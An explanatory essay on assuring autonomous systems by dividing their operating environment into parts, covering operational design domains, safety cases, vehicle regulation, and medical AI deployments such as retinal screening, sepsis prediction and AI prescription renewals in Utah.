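# Assuring Autonomous Systems by Dividing Their Operating Environment into Simpler Parts

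## What it means to divide an environment and assure the parts

An autonomous system is a machine or program that can make decisions without direct human control, such as a driverless car or a robot that carries parcels around an office. Before people rely on such a system, its developers have to show that it is safe where people will use it. This is much easier in a narrow, controlled setting than in an open one. One obvious idea is therefore to divide a complicated environment into simpler parts, show that the system is safe in each, and use those results to argue that it is safe in the whole environment.

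Suppose a vehicle's developers have good evidence that it is safe on dry motorways, on wet motorways and on city streets. This evidence doesn't by itself show that the vehicle will be safe on a trip that starts in a city, joins a motorway, runs into rain halfway and ends in another city. The city tests may all have taken place in dry weather. The vehicle may take too long to detect that the road has become wet. Perhaps nobody tested the slip road, where the vehicle slows from motorway speed and starts to encounter pedestrians. The developers may even have used a different standard of "safe" in each set of tests.

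### The basic terms

Assurance is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Developers usually set out the argument in a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a University of York manual by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), uses a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular use in a particular environment. Evidence from one environment therefore does not automatically apply to another.

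Regulators are also starting to rely on safety cases. The law firm Sidley (2026), in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes draft United Nations rules that call for a safety case from manufacturers instead of setting a single fixed performance figure. The rules cover the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. A UN forum approved global rules for such systems in June 2026 (UN News, 2026, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent governments a draft regulation, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it was still pending in early December.

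The operational domain is the set of conditions that a system may meet, whether or not anyone designed it for them. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, describes it through attributes of the surroundings: terrain, roads, weather and traffic. The operational design domain (ODD) is narrower. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on place, weather and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Shakeri criticizes this definition for leaving "operating condition" undefined and for not relating the ODD to the wider domain. Shakeri solves the second problem by making the ODD a subset of the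 operational domain.

Shakeri's example of an ODD has three statements: motorways only, no pedestrians, and a speed of up to 60 km/h. ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development and testing, gives the example of a motorway system limited to divided four-lane roads in dry conditions, which is close to the dry-motorway stretch of the trip above. The international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* treats the ODD of a vehicle that can drive anywhere (level 5 on SAE's scale) as unlimited.

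Shakeri also writes the operational domain as a product of sets, one for each attribute:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Here each Dᵢ holds the values that one attribute can take. If road type is {motorway, city street} and road surface is {dry, wet}, the product has four members. The developers in the example named three groups of tests, and the notation shows that "city streets" has to stand for two combinations. Real taxonomies of road conditions have far more than two attributes.

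A part is one of the simpler sets of conditions into which someone divides an environment. It can be as broad as "city streets" or as narrow as a micro-ODD, whose numerical bounds are tight enough to allow a proof for every condition inside it. A part specifies the conditions but not what happens under them, which scenarios describe. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish a scenario, which describes how one scene develops into others over time, from a scene, which is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. For example, a lorry ahead on a wet motorway is a scene, and it becomes part of a scenario if the lorry brakes and the car behind it swerves. Even a modest part contains an enormous number of scenarios.

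### Five conditions for arguing from parts to whole

For results about the parts to support a claim about the whole, five things have to hold.

1. The parts cover everything that the system will meet. This fails when the vehicle arrives on a wet city street and its developers tested city streets only in the dry.
2. The system is safe in each part. This fails when the developers define a part too coarsely, for instance by testing with "people" and overlooking the ways in which children differ from adults.
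3. The system recognises which part it is in. This fails when rain turns to sleet and then to snow, with no clear moment at which one becomes the other.
4. The system crosses safely between parts. This fails when the vehicle leaves the motorway at a speed that was fine a moment earlier and finds a pedestrian crossing at the end of the slip road.
5. The separate results combine into a valid claim about the whole. This fails when developers calculate an overall crash rate from the exposure of their test fleet, meaning the share of distance it drove in each part, and customers then do most of their driving somewhere else.

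Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. For example, engineers can easily achieve coverage on paper by adding a last part called "everything else". Hawkins and colleagues do something close to this. At the top of their argument, they split the safety claim into one for operation inside the defined context and one for operation outside it. Together these cover every case, but the difficulty moves into the second claim, and they concede that engineers can analyse only the outside features they can imagine.

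Much the same problem exists within a single part. Hawkins and colleagues say that an urban street has too many possible scenarios for anyone to list them all. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) makes the same point about design, that engineers cannot capture every relevant scenario in the open world in advance. An environment too complex or too changeable to specify fully at design time is called an open context. Developers may therefore cover every combination of road and weather and still miss the scenario that causes a crash. A claim that the vehicle is safe "on city streets" always extrapolates from the scenarios they thought of or observed.

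Smaller parts help here because each contains less variety, but they also create more boundaries. With n parts there can be as many as n(n − 1) crossings, counting each direction separately, which gives 6 for three parts and 380 for twenty. Many of these will never occur on a real road (a vehicle does not pass straight from a multi-storey car park to a motorway), but somebody has to establish which ones. Hawkins and colleagues warn that describing the environment in too little detail hides differences that matter for safety, while too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

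Recognizing a boundary is hard because a system has to rely on its sensors. In one of the York examples, a car has to stay out of rain above a certain intensity but can't directly measure whether the rain has reached that limit. Its designers instead use the point at which the automatic wipers switch to rapid, which is below the permitted maximum and so leaves a safety margin. Hawkins and colleagues think that boundaries can't be recognized perfectly and that designers will always need such approximations and margins. Margins help little when conditions change too quickly for a vehicle to avoid them, as in a flash flood.

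Another of the paper's examples, an autonomous ship, shows why crossing from one part of the environment to another needs its own condition. The ship can steer itself where the channel is wide enough, so in a waterway of varying width it may hand control to the crew and take it back repeatedly. Keeping control as the channel narrows is dangerous, but giving it up in a wide channel can also be dangerous if the crew are not ready. In the second case, the danger comes from the handover, even though both the ship and the crew may be capable of steering in the water around them.

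Researchers who try to prove such a result face the same requirements. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that a vehicle that drives safely in each of a few types of driving situation will drive safely in any scenario, given some rules about how one situation follows another. They identify two separate problems, completeness (whether their set of driving policies is enough for all circumstances) and correctness of the composition (whether combining safe policies produces safe behaviour). These correspond to the first and fifth conditions, and the rules about succession belong to the fourth. They mostly assume recognition, by taking perception as solved.

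### Dividing the environment and dividing the system

That assumption depends on a different kind of division, and the two are easy to confuse. Engineers commonly divide the driving system into modules that perceive the surroundings, predict what others will do, plan a path, and control the steering and brakes. Dividing the environment instead separates the conditions in which the whole vehicle operates. For example, "the vehicle is safe on wet motorways" is a claim about one part of the environment, while "the braking controller meets its specification" is a claim about a module.

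Developers can divide the environment without dividing the system, or the system without the environment. Some build end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into a path for the vehicle. These systems have few internal components to check separately, but developers can still test them separately on dry motorways, wet motorways and city streets. Hawkins and colleagues also use different argument patterns for the two divisions. One pattern separates operation inside the defined context from operation outside it, and another follows safety requirements down through successive levels of the design.

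According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), engineers still struggle to break down a measure of safety for the whole vehicle into pass-or-fail criteria for individual tests, however they build the system. Dividing the environment neatly would not remove that difficulty.

In practice, the environment and the system are often divided together. Bozga and Sifakis give their autopilot a separate control policy for each type of driving situation, so dividing the environment also divides the software. They also draw on assume-guarantee contracts, which state that a component will behave in a specified way if its surroundings meet specified conditions. A separate perception module gives the autopilot an annotated map of nearby roads, signals and obstacles, so their result about driving situations holds only if that map is accurate. Similarly, evidence about wet motorways is of little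 use to the developers of the vehicle in the example if the rain sensor reports that a wet motorway is dry.

### Restriction and composition

People divide environments for two purposes. The first is restriction, which means letting the system operate only where the evidence is good. In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins says developers must then demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions end, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by entering a minimal risk condition such as a safe stop. If the evidence still falls short, developers may have to restrict the conditions further. They can often keep doing this until they can defend the system's safety, but the vehicle can then go to fewer places.

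European law largely takes this approach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) opened official approval of fully automated vehicles for only three uses: travel within a predefined area, travel on a predefined route with fixed end points, and automated parking. The vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, fog, time of day and road category, and must anticipate leaving its ODD. When it reaches the boundary, it must bring itself to a stable, stopped state.

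In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift a cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. It started with automated parking, which takes place in a confined area at no more than 30 km/h. Parking came first partly because of this narrow scope, but the European Commission also said that products were ready for large-scale use and that steering and braking rules now fitted them.

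The second purpose is composition, which means building a claim about a large environment from claims about small ones. Success at restriction does not establish such a claim, most clearly because the vehicle must also cross the boundaries between the small environments. A restricted vehicle can respond to the end of its ODD by stopping. The 2022 rules require vehicles that people can also drive manually to be at a standstill before they switch between manual and automated driving. But on the trip from city to city, the vehicle has to keep driving at speed as it passes from dry motorway to wet motorway. If a regulator had approved it separately for each of the three parts, the approvals would permit three modes of driving, each of which stops at the edge of its own part. A vehicle that stopped whenever it began to rain would be useless and probably dangerous on a motorway.

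Restriction and composition also differ in what they must cover. Under restriction, the manufacturer chooses the ODD and can leave out a hard case such as snow. Composition starts with a target, such as every trip between two cities in any season, and the parts must together cover all of it, including snow. Coverage can still be a problem under restriction. Hawkins points out that a condition developers leave out of the ODD description may also be left out of the assurance work and turn up later as an unexpected hazard.

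Restriction provides some of what composition needs: evidence of safety within parts and some evidence that the vehicle can recognise the edge of a part. Developers of deployed vehicles have started with this evidence and widened their ODDs. The rest of what composition needs takes separate work. For example, under the Commission's parking rules, if a vehicle has other automated driving features, the manufacturer must also ensure that they interact safely with the parking feature.

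## Why clinics and other constrained settings are easier to assure than open roads

Clinics and mines, like the confined areas where Europe allows automated parking, have advantages that open roads lack. But people can easily take these advantages for granted, and some medical systems have disappointed because a constraint that everyone assumed would be present was missing in practice.

In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton, then a safety director at the engineering company Bosch, explained that safety engineers would like to analyse an environment until they have a finite set of requirements, each with a clear test of whether the system meets it. They can then use established methods. Roads are an open context, and Burton argued that this analysis will never be complete for driving, partly because some hazards will come from things that nobody realised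 could affect the vehicle.

A motorway is already a constrained setting to some extent. All the traffic on one carriageway goes the same way, vehicles join and leave only at certain places, and pedestrians and cyclists are not supposed to be there. City streets have few of these limits, which is one reason nobody can list all their scenarios. One of Burton's examples of a limited driving task is keeping in lane on a stretch of highway between exits. However, the higher speeds on a motorway leave less time to deal with surprises, such as a pedestrian on the carriageway.

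### What a constrained setting contributes

Screening for diabetic retinopathy is a useful comparison with driving. This retinal damage from diabetes can cause blindness if it is not caught early. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, its first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph a patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. No clinician has to look at the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the system and the trial behind its authorisation.

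Far fewer things vary in this setting than on a road. The software always receives four photographs of the same part of the body, taken from the same angles. Patients still differ in ways that affect its accuracy. For example, it gave more false alarms for people under 65, probably because younger retinas reflect more light. But researchers can list most of these differences and test for them. The retina also doesn't react to the software. On a road, a driver who sees an automated car hesitate may pull out in front of it, so the car's behaviour changes the situation it has to handle.

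The clinic also controls the images the software receives. Every site in the trial used the same model of camera and took two views of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and the other on the fovea. A separate algorithm checked the focus, exposure, colour and field of view, and rejected images that were not good enough. Carmakers can choose their sensors, but they have no control over the low sun, spray and dirt that the sensors are exposed to.

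This control lasts only as long as the equipment stays the same. The maker of IDx-DR later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast image of each eye and covers less of the retina. Although the image-quality software was essentially unchanged, the company ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, as *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes.

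A trained person is also present in the clinic. The operators in the original trial had never photographed an eye, and each received four hours of standard training on how to take the images and what to do when the software rejected them. That isn't much, but the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers around an automated car have usually had no training in dealing with one.

Clinic staff can check a patient's age, diagnosis and history before they take a photograph, whereas an automated car can't screen the pedestrians it meets, some of whom may be drunk. The trial enrolled people aged 22 or over who had diabetes, no symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, anyone who had had laser treatment, injections or surgery for the retina, and anyone too sensitive to light to be photographed.

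Stopping also carries little risk in a clinic. If the software rejected the images, the operator could retake them, up to three attempts. If these failed, the operator gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils, waited up to 30 minutes and made up to three more attempts. If the images were still poor, the software gave no diagnosis, and in ordinary use a clinic can refer such a patient to a specialist. Referral serves the same purpose as a minimal risk condition for a vehicle. A half-hour delay makes no difference to a disease that develops over years, whereas a car at 110 km/h travels about 30 metres every second and may cause a crash by stopping.

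Medical cases are also easy to count, and experts can often check the results. In eye screening, the software gives one answer per patient, and a specialist can grade the same eye independently. This let Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues test another product on stored images from 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 clinics (*The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, 2019). Rerunning software on stored images is a fair test because the eye would have looked the same whatever the software concluded. A recording of a drive is less useful, since the other drivers would have behaved differently if the car had. Driving also has no natural unit to count, and serious crashes are so rare that developers must test over enormous distances to measure how often they happen.

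Medical regulation turns many of these limits into formal conditions. A manufacturer seeks approval for a stated intended use and has to provide evidence that supports it. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use by health care providers to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. An intended use works much like an ODD, because the approval doesn't cover anything outside it, though it mostly describes people and purposes rather than surroundings. Clinic staff can check whether a patient falls within the intended use, whereas an ADS has to detect the edge of its ODD for itself, usually while moving.

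The software's stated purpose matters as much as the choice of patient. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. Its designers did not intend it to find glaucoma, so Abràmoff and colleagues did not count the other six as errors. But a patient who took a clear result to mean their eyes were healthy would be relying on the software for something nobody had shown it could do.

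### The IDx-DR trial and what followed

The trial took place at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. IDx, the company behind the system, funded the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. An outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the software and the results until the data were final. Of the 900 people who enrolled, 892 completed every procedure. Expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, along with scans of retinal thickness. Readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then graded these images without knowing what the software had reported.

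The researchers could fully analyse the results for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of the 198 and cleared 556 of the other 621. After the planned statistical adjustments, its sensitivity (the share of people with more than mild disease whom it flags) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of other people whom it clears) was 90.7%. The software produced a result for 96.1% of the people the readers had graded. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

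These results were good enough for authorisation, but the margin was narrower than it looks. Both estimates exceeded their targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the formal statistical tests used lower thresholds of 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity also went down to 81.8%, below the target.

About 48% of the 73 people whom the researchers could not analyse had cloudy lenses, or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the rest. Of the 73, 33 could not be analysed because the software had rejected their images, and 10 of those 33 had the disease. The process is therefore safe only if the clinic reliably sends such people to a specialist.

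An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected sensitivity to fall in clinics. They thought the likely reasons were a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by newly trained staff instead of experts, and a less selected group of patients. Part of the ten-point drop therefore comes from the stricter standard rather than worse performance. Still, if accuracy can fall this far with a fixed camera and screened patients, laboratory results are weak evidence of how a system will perform in a setting with fewer controls.

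Autonomous retinal screening has since spread. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics for IDx-DR. It also notes that, unusually, the manufacturer takes on contractual liability instead of the clinician. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three pivotal studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Like those in the 2017 trial, these patients had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Companies have thus extended the evidence mainly by running new studies for new cameras and products, rather than by applying the original result to them.

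### Clinics in Thailand

Google's system for detecting the same disease was used in 11 clinics in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses who used it. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, and getting a specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks. The software was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes.

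In practice, the system often gave no answer. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system also had to upload the images, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said the clinic screened only ten patients in two hours one morning. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work.

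The missing constraint was control over the inputs. The developers had set a standard for the images, but the clinics did not have the lighting or time to meet it reliably. Poor photographs alone may not explain the difference from the American IDx-DR trial, where the first set of photographs was good enough for only about 65% of participants. That figure counts people and the Thai figure counts images, so the two aren't directly comparable. Repeated attempts and eye drops produced usable photographs for most of the other participants in the IDx-DR trial, but a nurse with dozens of patients an hour has much less time for either.

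The problems that Beede and colleagues documented were mainly refusals, not wrong diagnoses. A cautious system should reject a blurred photograph, but these refusals reduced permissiveness, meaning how freely a system can operate without breaking its safety constraints. In medicine, too many refusals can also become a safety problem, because a patient who can't make the second journey may go without a diagnosis.

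*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* is a larger study, covering 7,651 patients in the Thai national screening programme from December 2018 to March 2020. Accuracy was better, at 94.7% for sight-threatening disease, but regional specialists checked every image for safety, so the screening was not fully autonomous. The programme referred 31.5% of patients onward, for reasons that included unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as retinal disease.

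Richer health systems have had similar problems. The Hospitalist reported that the Temple University system in the United States had difficulty getting usable retinal images from primary care. One suggestion was to replace manual cameras with robotic ones. Meeting the constraint on image quality would then depend on the equipment rather than on staff.

### A sepsis model in different hospitals

The first Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals installed, shows that a hospital's trained staff, identified patients and detailed records may not be enough to assure a system used there. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can damage the organs and kill. The model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff, who then decide what to do. It isn't autonomous, but it is a good test of whether evidence from one constrained setting carries over to another that looks the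 same. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so chance would give 0.5. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

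Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how the company defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated onset to when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Dating onset this way gives a model credit for finding cases that doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after clinicians had acted.

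The constraint missing here was a checkable outcome. Several experts can grade the same retinal photograph, but doctors often can't tell until afterwards whether a patient had sepsis, and their records depend partly on what they suspected at the time. A hospital can therefore have hundreds of thousands of cases and still measure something other than whether patients had sepsis.

The first model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across external tests. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from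 other problems in very sick people. Hospital wards were therefore too varied to treat as a single part of the operating environment.

Epic's second version deals with both problems. It is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

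Even after this local training, the sites needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, and about 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count available. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally.

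### Prescriptions in Utah and a surgical robot

Since January 2026, Utah has allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system is limited to renewals of about 190 common medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid problems, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*. When it approves a renewal, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy.

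The state staged its review by drug class. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class before the system can prescribe drugs of that class by itself, and that reviewers then sample about 10% of prescriptions at random. Each drug class is therefore a separate part with its own evidence, so a good record with thyroid drugs does not allow the system to prescribe blood pressure drugs by itself.

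This is a sensible design, but 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. If physicians found no mistakes in a class, they could be 95% confident only that the true error rate was below about 1.2%, and that assumes later patients resemble the first 250. Dividing by drug class can also miss hazards that depend on the patient, who may take medicines from several classes or have developed kidney disease since the last prescription.

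The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require that the system have access to the patient's existing health record from an in-person provider, and compared this with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is reasonable, because clinicians often work with incomplete records too. It also shows that a medical setting doesn't guarantee good information about the patient.

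The safeguards did not persuade all doctors. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot program's immediate suspension (Cabrera, 2026, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*) in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*).

The legal limits were also looser than those around IDx-DR. State and federal law do not normally let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. A 12-month agreement between the state and the company sets the conditions.

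In October, Utah added three pilots, including one that covers initial prescriptions for acne (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Success with renewals is only weak evidence that a system can handle initial prescriptions, because a renewal starts from a decision that a clinician has already made about the patient.

Like a clinic, an operating theatre has fixed equipment, expert staff and a well-documented patient, but a surgeon who meets sudden bleeding can't stop and reschedule. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their robot, SRT-H, had completed a 17-step phase of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders without human help. The organs were outside the body, so the robot didn't have to cope with breathing or bleeding. The experiment is good evidence of the robot's skill on those organs, but little evidence of how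 it would perform on living patients.

### A mine with driverless trucks

An open-pit mine has few controlled inputs, but its operator owns the roads and decides who may enter the area where driverless trucks work. The operator also trains those people and equips the staffed vehicles so that the trucks' control system can track them. If something goes wrong, the operator can stop every truck. This reduces production, but the trucks don't have members of the public driving behind them at motorway speed.

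Conditions inside the fence still vary. Rain makes haul roads slippery, rocks fall from loads, and the mine changes shape as digging continues, so staff must keep updating the trucks' maps. The tracking protects only vehicles carrying the equipment. A visitor's car without it would bring back one of the main difficulties of a public road, an unknown vehicle with an untrained driver.

### Which constraints need enforcing

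Some of the advantages of retinal screening come from the task itself. A retina does not react to the software, diabetic retinopathy develops slowly enough to allow a second appointment, and patients arrive one at a time. These conditions hold even in a badly run clinic because nobody has to maintain them. They don't apply to medicine in general, since sepsis can develop within hours and surgery can't always wait.

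Most of the other constraints hold only because somebody enforces them. Staff have to use the right camera in adequate light, select the right patients and make sure that patients whose images fail reach a specialist. Developers have to define the outcome properly, and each hospital may have to check the system on its own patients. A safety case for a clinical system should therefore treat these constraints as claims that need evidence. In Thailand, an observer who timed the work and measured the light could have found much of the problem before the software arrived.

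Developers of automated vehicles can also reduce the number of things that vary, by restricting the operational design domain (ODD) and by choosing and cleaning the sensors. But other road users still react to the vehicle, and the vehicle does not have half an hour to get a better image. Dividing a road environment into smaller parts therefore reproduces only some of the conditions that make a clinic easier to assure.

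Enforcing limits on a road also creates risks that a clinic mostly avoids. Burton warns against adding too many restrictions. A vehicle that may drive only in certain light has to measure the light continuously, and that measurement can fail. If a human driver takes over whenever conditions fall outside the limits, each extra limit also leads to more handovers, which carry the same kind of danger as on the autonomous ship.

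## How an operational design domain is specified

A driverless car can detect that it is reaching the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) only if someone has specified them. Testers need the same specification to choose scenarios, and a city council needs it to judge whether a vehicle would suit its streets. A useful specification names the conditions that matter and gives each one a measurable limit, because a term like "good weather" is too vague for any of these uses.

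Engineers can choose conditions from standard lists and write the limits in machine-readable languages. Researchers have also proposed building up the description alongside the system's design, or calculating it from recorded data. None of these methods removes the problem of the open context.

### Standard lists of conditions

The British Standards Institution (BSI) issued one such list, or taxonomy, in August 2020. *PAS 1883* (Khastgir, 2020) sorts conditions into three classes. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover the weather and the atmosphere. Dynamic elements cover things that move, including other traffic and the automated vehicle itself. Each class has subdivisions. For example, scenery includes the "drivable area", which has entries for road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface.

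Developers can choose how much detail to specify, but under Khastgir's rules, anyone who chooses a broad attribute must comply with all the more specific attributes under it, even those they don't mention. An ODD that allows "rain" therefore also allows a cloudburst. Limits can also depend on each other. In one of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 mph without rain and up to 40 mph in rain.

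The 2020 edition of *PAS 1883* did not specify how to write the definition down. The international standard ISO 34503 has the same three classes and adds a format that lets statements include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another condition. ISO (2023) also asks for objective boundaries, and counts connectivity as an environmental condition alongside weather, airborne particles and light. A street with no mobile signal can therefore be outside a vehicle's ODD even in clear weather. BSI withdrew the 2020 edition on 25 March 2025 and released a new *PAS 1883* (2025) the same month as a guide to using the ISO standard.

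Koopman and Fratrik (2019) had already published a longer list, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, because they were dissatisfied with a short one from the US government that ended in "other domain constraints". In their experience of autonomous vehicle projects, these other constraints were numerous and hard to think of. These constraints include social norms, how drivers and pedestrians signal to each other, the age of the map, and rare events that the vehicle still has to handle, such as toll booths and police traffic stops.

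Koopman and Fratrik add separate lists for objects and events, for the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and for faults. The objects include funeral processions and street dining, and the faults include bald tyres and insects smashed against a sensor. Faults can change which environmental conditions are safe, even though they are not environmental conditions themselves. For example, a wet road that is fine on good tyres may be dangerous on bald ones. ISO deals with the vehicle's internal state in an annex.

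Koopman and Fratrik want developers to consider every combination across the four lists, and either handle it or declare it out of scope. Ten entries on each list would give 10,000 combinations. Even rare combinations can occur regularly in a large fleet. If 1,000 vehicles each drive 100 km a day, the fleet would meet a once-in-a-million-kilometres event about three times a month. Koopman and Fratrik also say that their own list is almost certainly incomplete, and that a combination of factors can be dangerous even after developers have dealt with each factor separately.

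### An ODD for a shuttle

Suppose a town wants a driverless shuttle to run between its railway station and its hospital. A short ODD, with illustrative figures, might read:

- The shuttle uses one mapped 3 km route, on roads with a speed limit of 30 km/h or less and a gradient of no more than 8%.
- The light at road level is at least 1,000 lux, roughly that of a dull day.
- Rainfall is no more than 5 mm/h, visibility is at least 150 m, the air temperature is between 4 and 35 °C, and no snow is falling.
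- Other road users are cars, vans, buses, cyclists and pedestrians.
- The shuttle travels at up to 20 km/h, or up to 12 km/h while rain is falling.
- Any condition that this list does not mention is outside the ODD.

This specification is much better than "low speeds in good weather" because instruments can check most of it. But it leaves important things undefined, and adding each one would involve a tradeoff.

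Grip is one condition the developers could specify. When the rain stops, the shuttle may speed up to 20 km/h although the road is still wet, and in autumn the road may be covered in leaves. From 20 km/h, the braking distance is about 2.2 m if the coefficient of friction is 0.7, but 7.9 m if it is 0.2. The developers could require a coefficient of at least 0.4, but they would then need to measure friction as the shuttle drives and test its braking on several surfaces, and the town would lose the service on slippery mornings.

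The word "pedestrians" is also unrestricted. Under Khastgir's rule, it includes children, wheelchair users and a crowd leaving a football match, and a route to a hospital will have more people on crutches than most routes. If the developers test adults, children and wheelchair users in dry and wet weather and at three light levels, one crossing test becomes 18. They could instead exclude dense crowds, but the shuttle would then have to estimate crowd density.

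The third omission is a person directing traffic, such as a police officer who waves the shuttle through a red light. Developers could train the shuttle to recognise hand signals, which takes many examples and a reliable way to tell an officer from somebody waving to a friend. They could pass the decision to a remote operator, which takes staff time and makes a good mobile connection part of the ODD. Or they could leave hand signals outside the ODD, as the last line of the list does. The shuttle would then have to stop when it met one, possibly in the path of an ambulance. It would also still have to recognise the signal to determine that it had left its ODD. Developers usually have to build a way to detect even the conditions they exclude.

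### Designed conditions and actual conditions

Shakeri objects to the name "ODD taxonomy", which BSI and ISO have used for their lists of road features. Any road might have these features, so the lists describe the wider operational domain, whereas an ODD is specific to one system and changes whenever its engineers fit a different sensor.

This affects what people mean by coverage. If the shuttle's testers try every combination of conditions that the ODD allows and report 100% coverage, they have compared their tests only with the developers' description. The list of road users above omits ambulances, even though the route ends at a hospital. To find this gap, somebody has to compare the ODD with the route itself.

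Automatically generated tests can have the same gaps. When Shakeri wrote in 2024, no method was known for generating scenarios from the attributes of the operational domain. Existing work started from an ODD, so the tests would miss anything the ODD left out.

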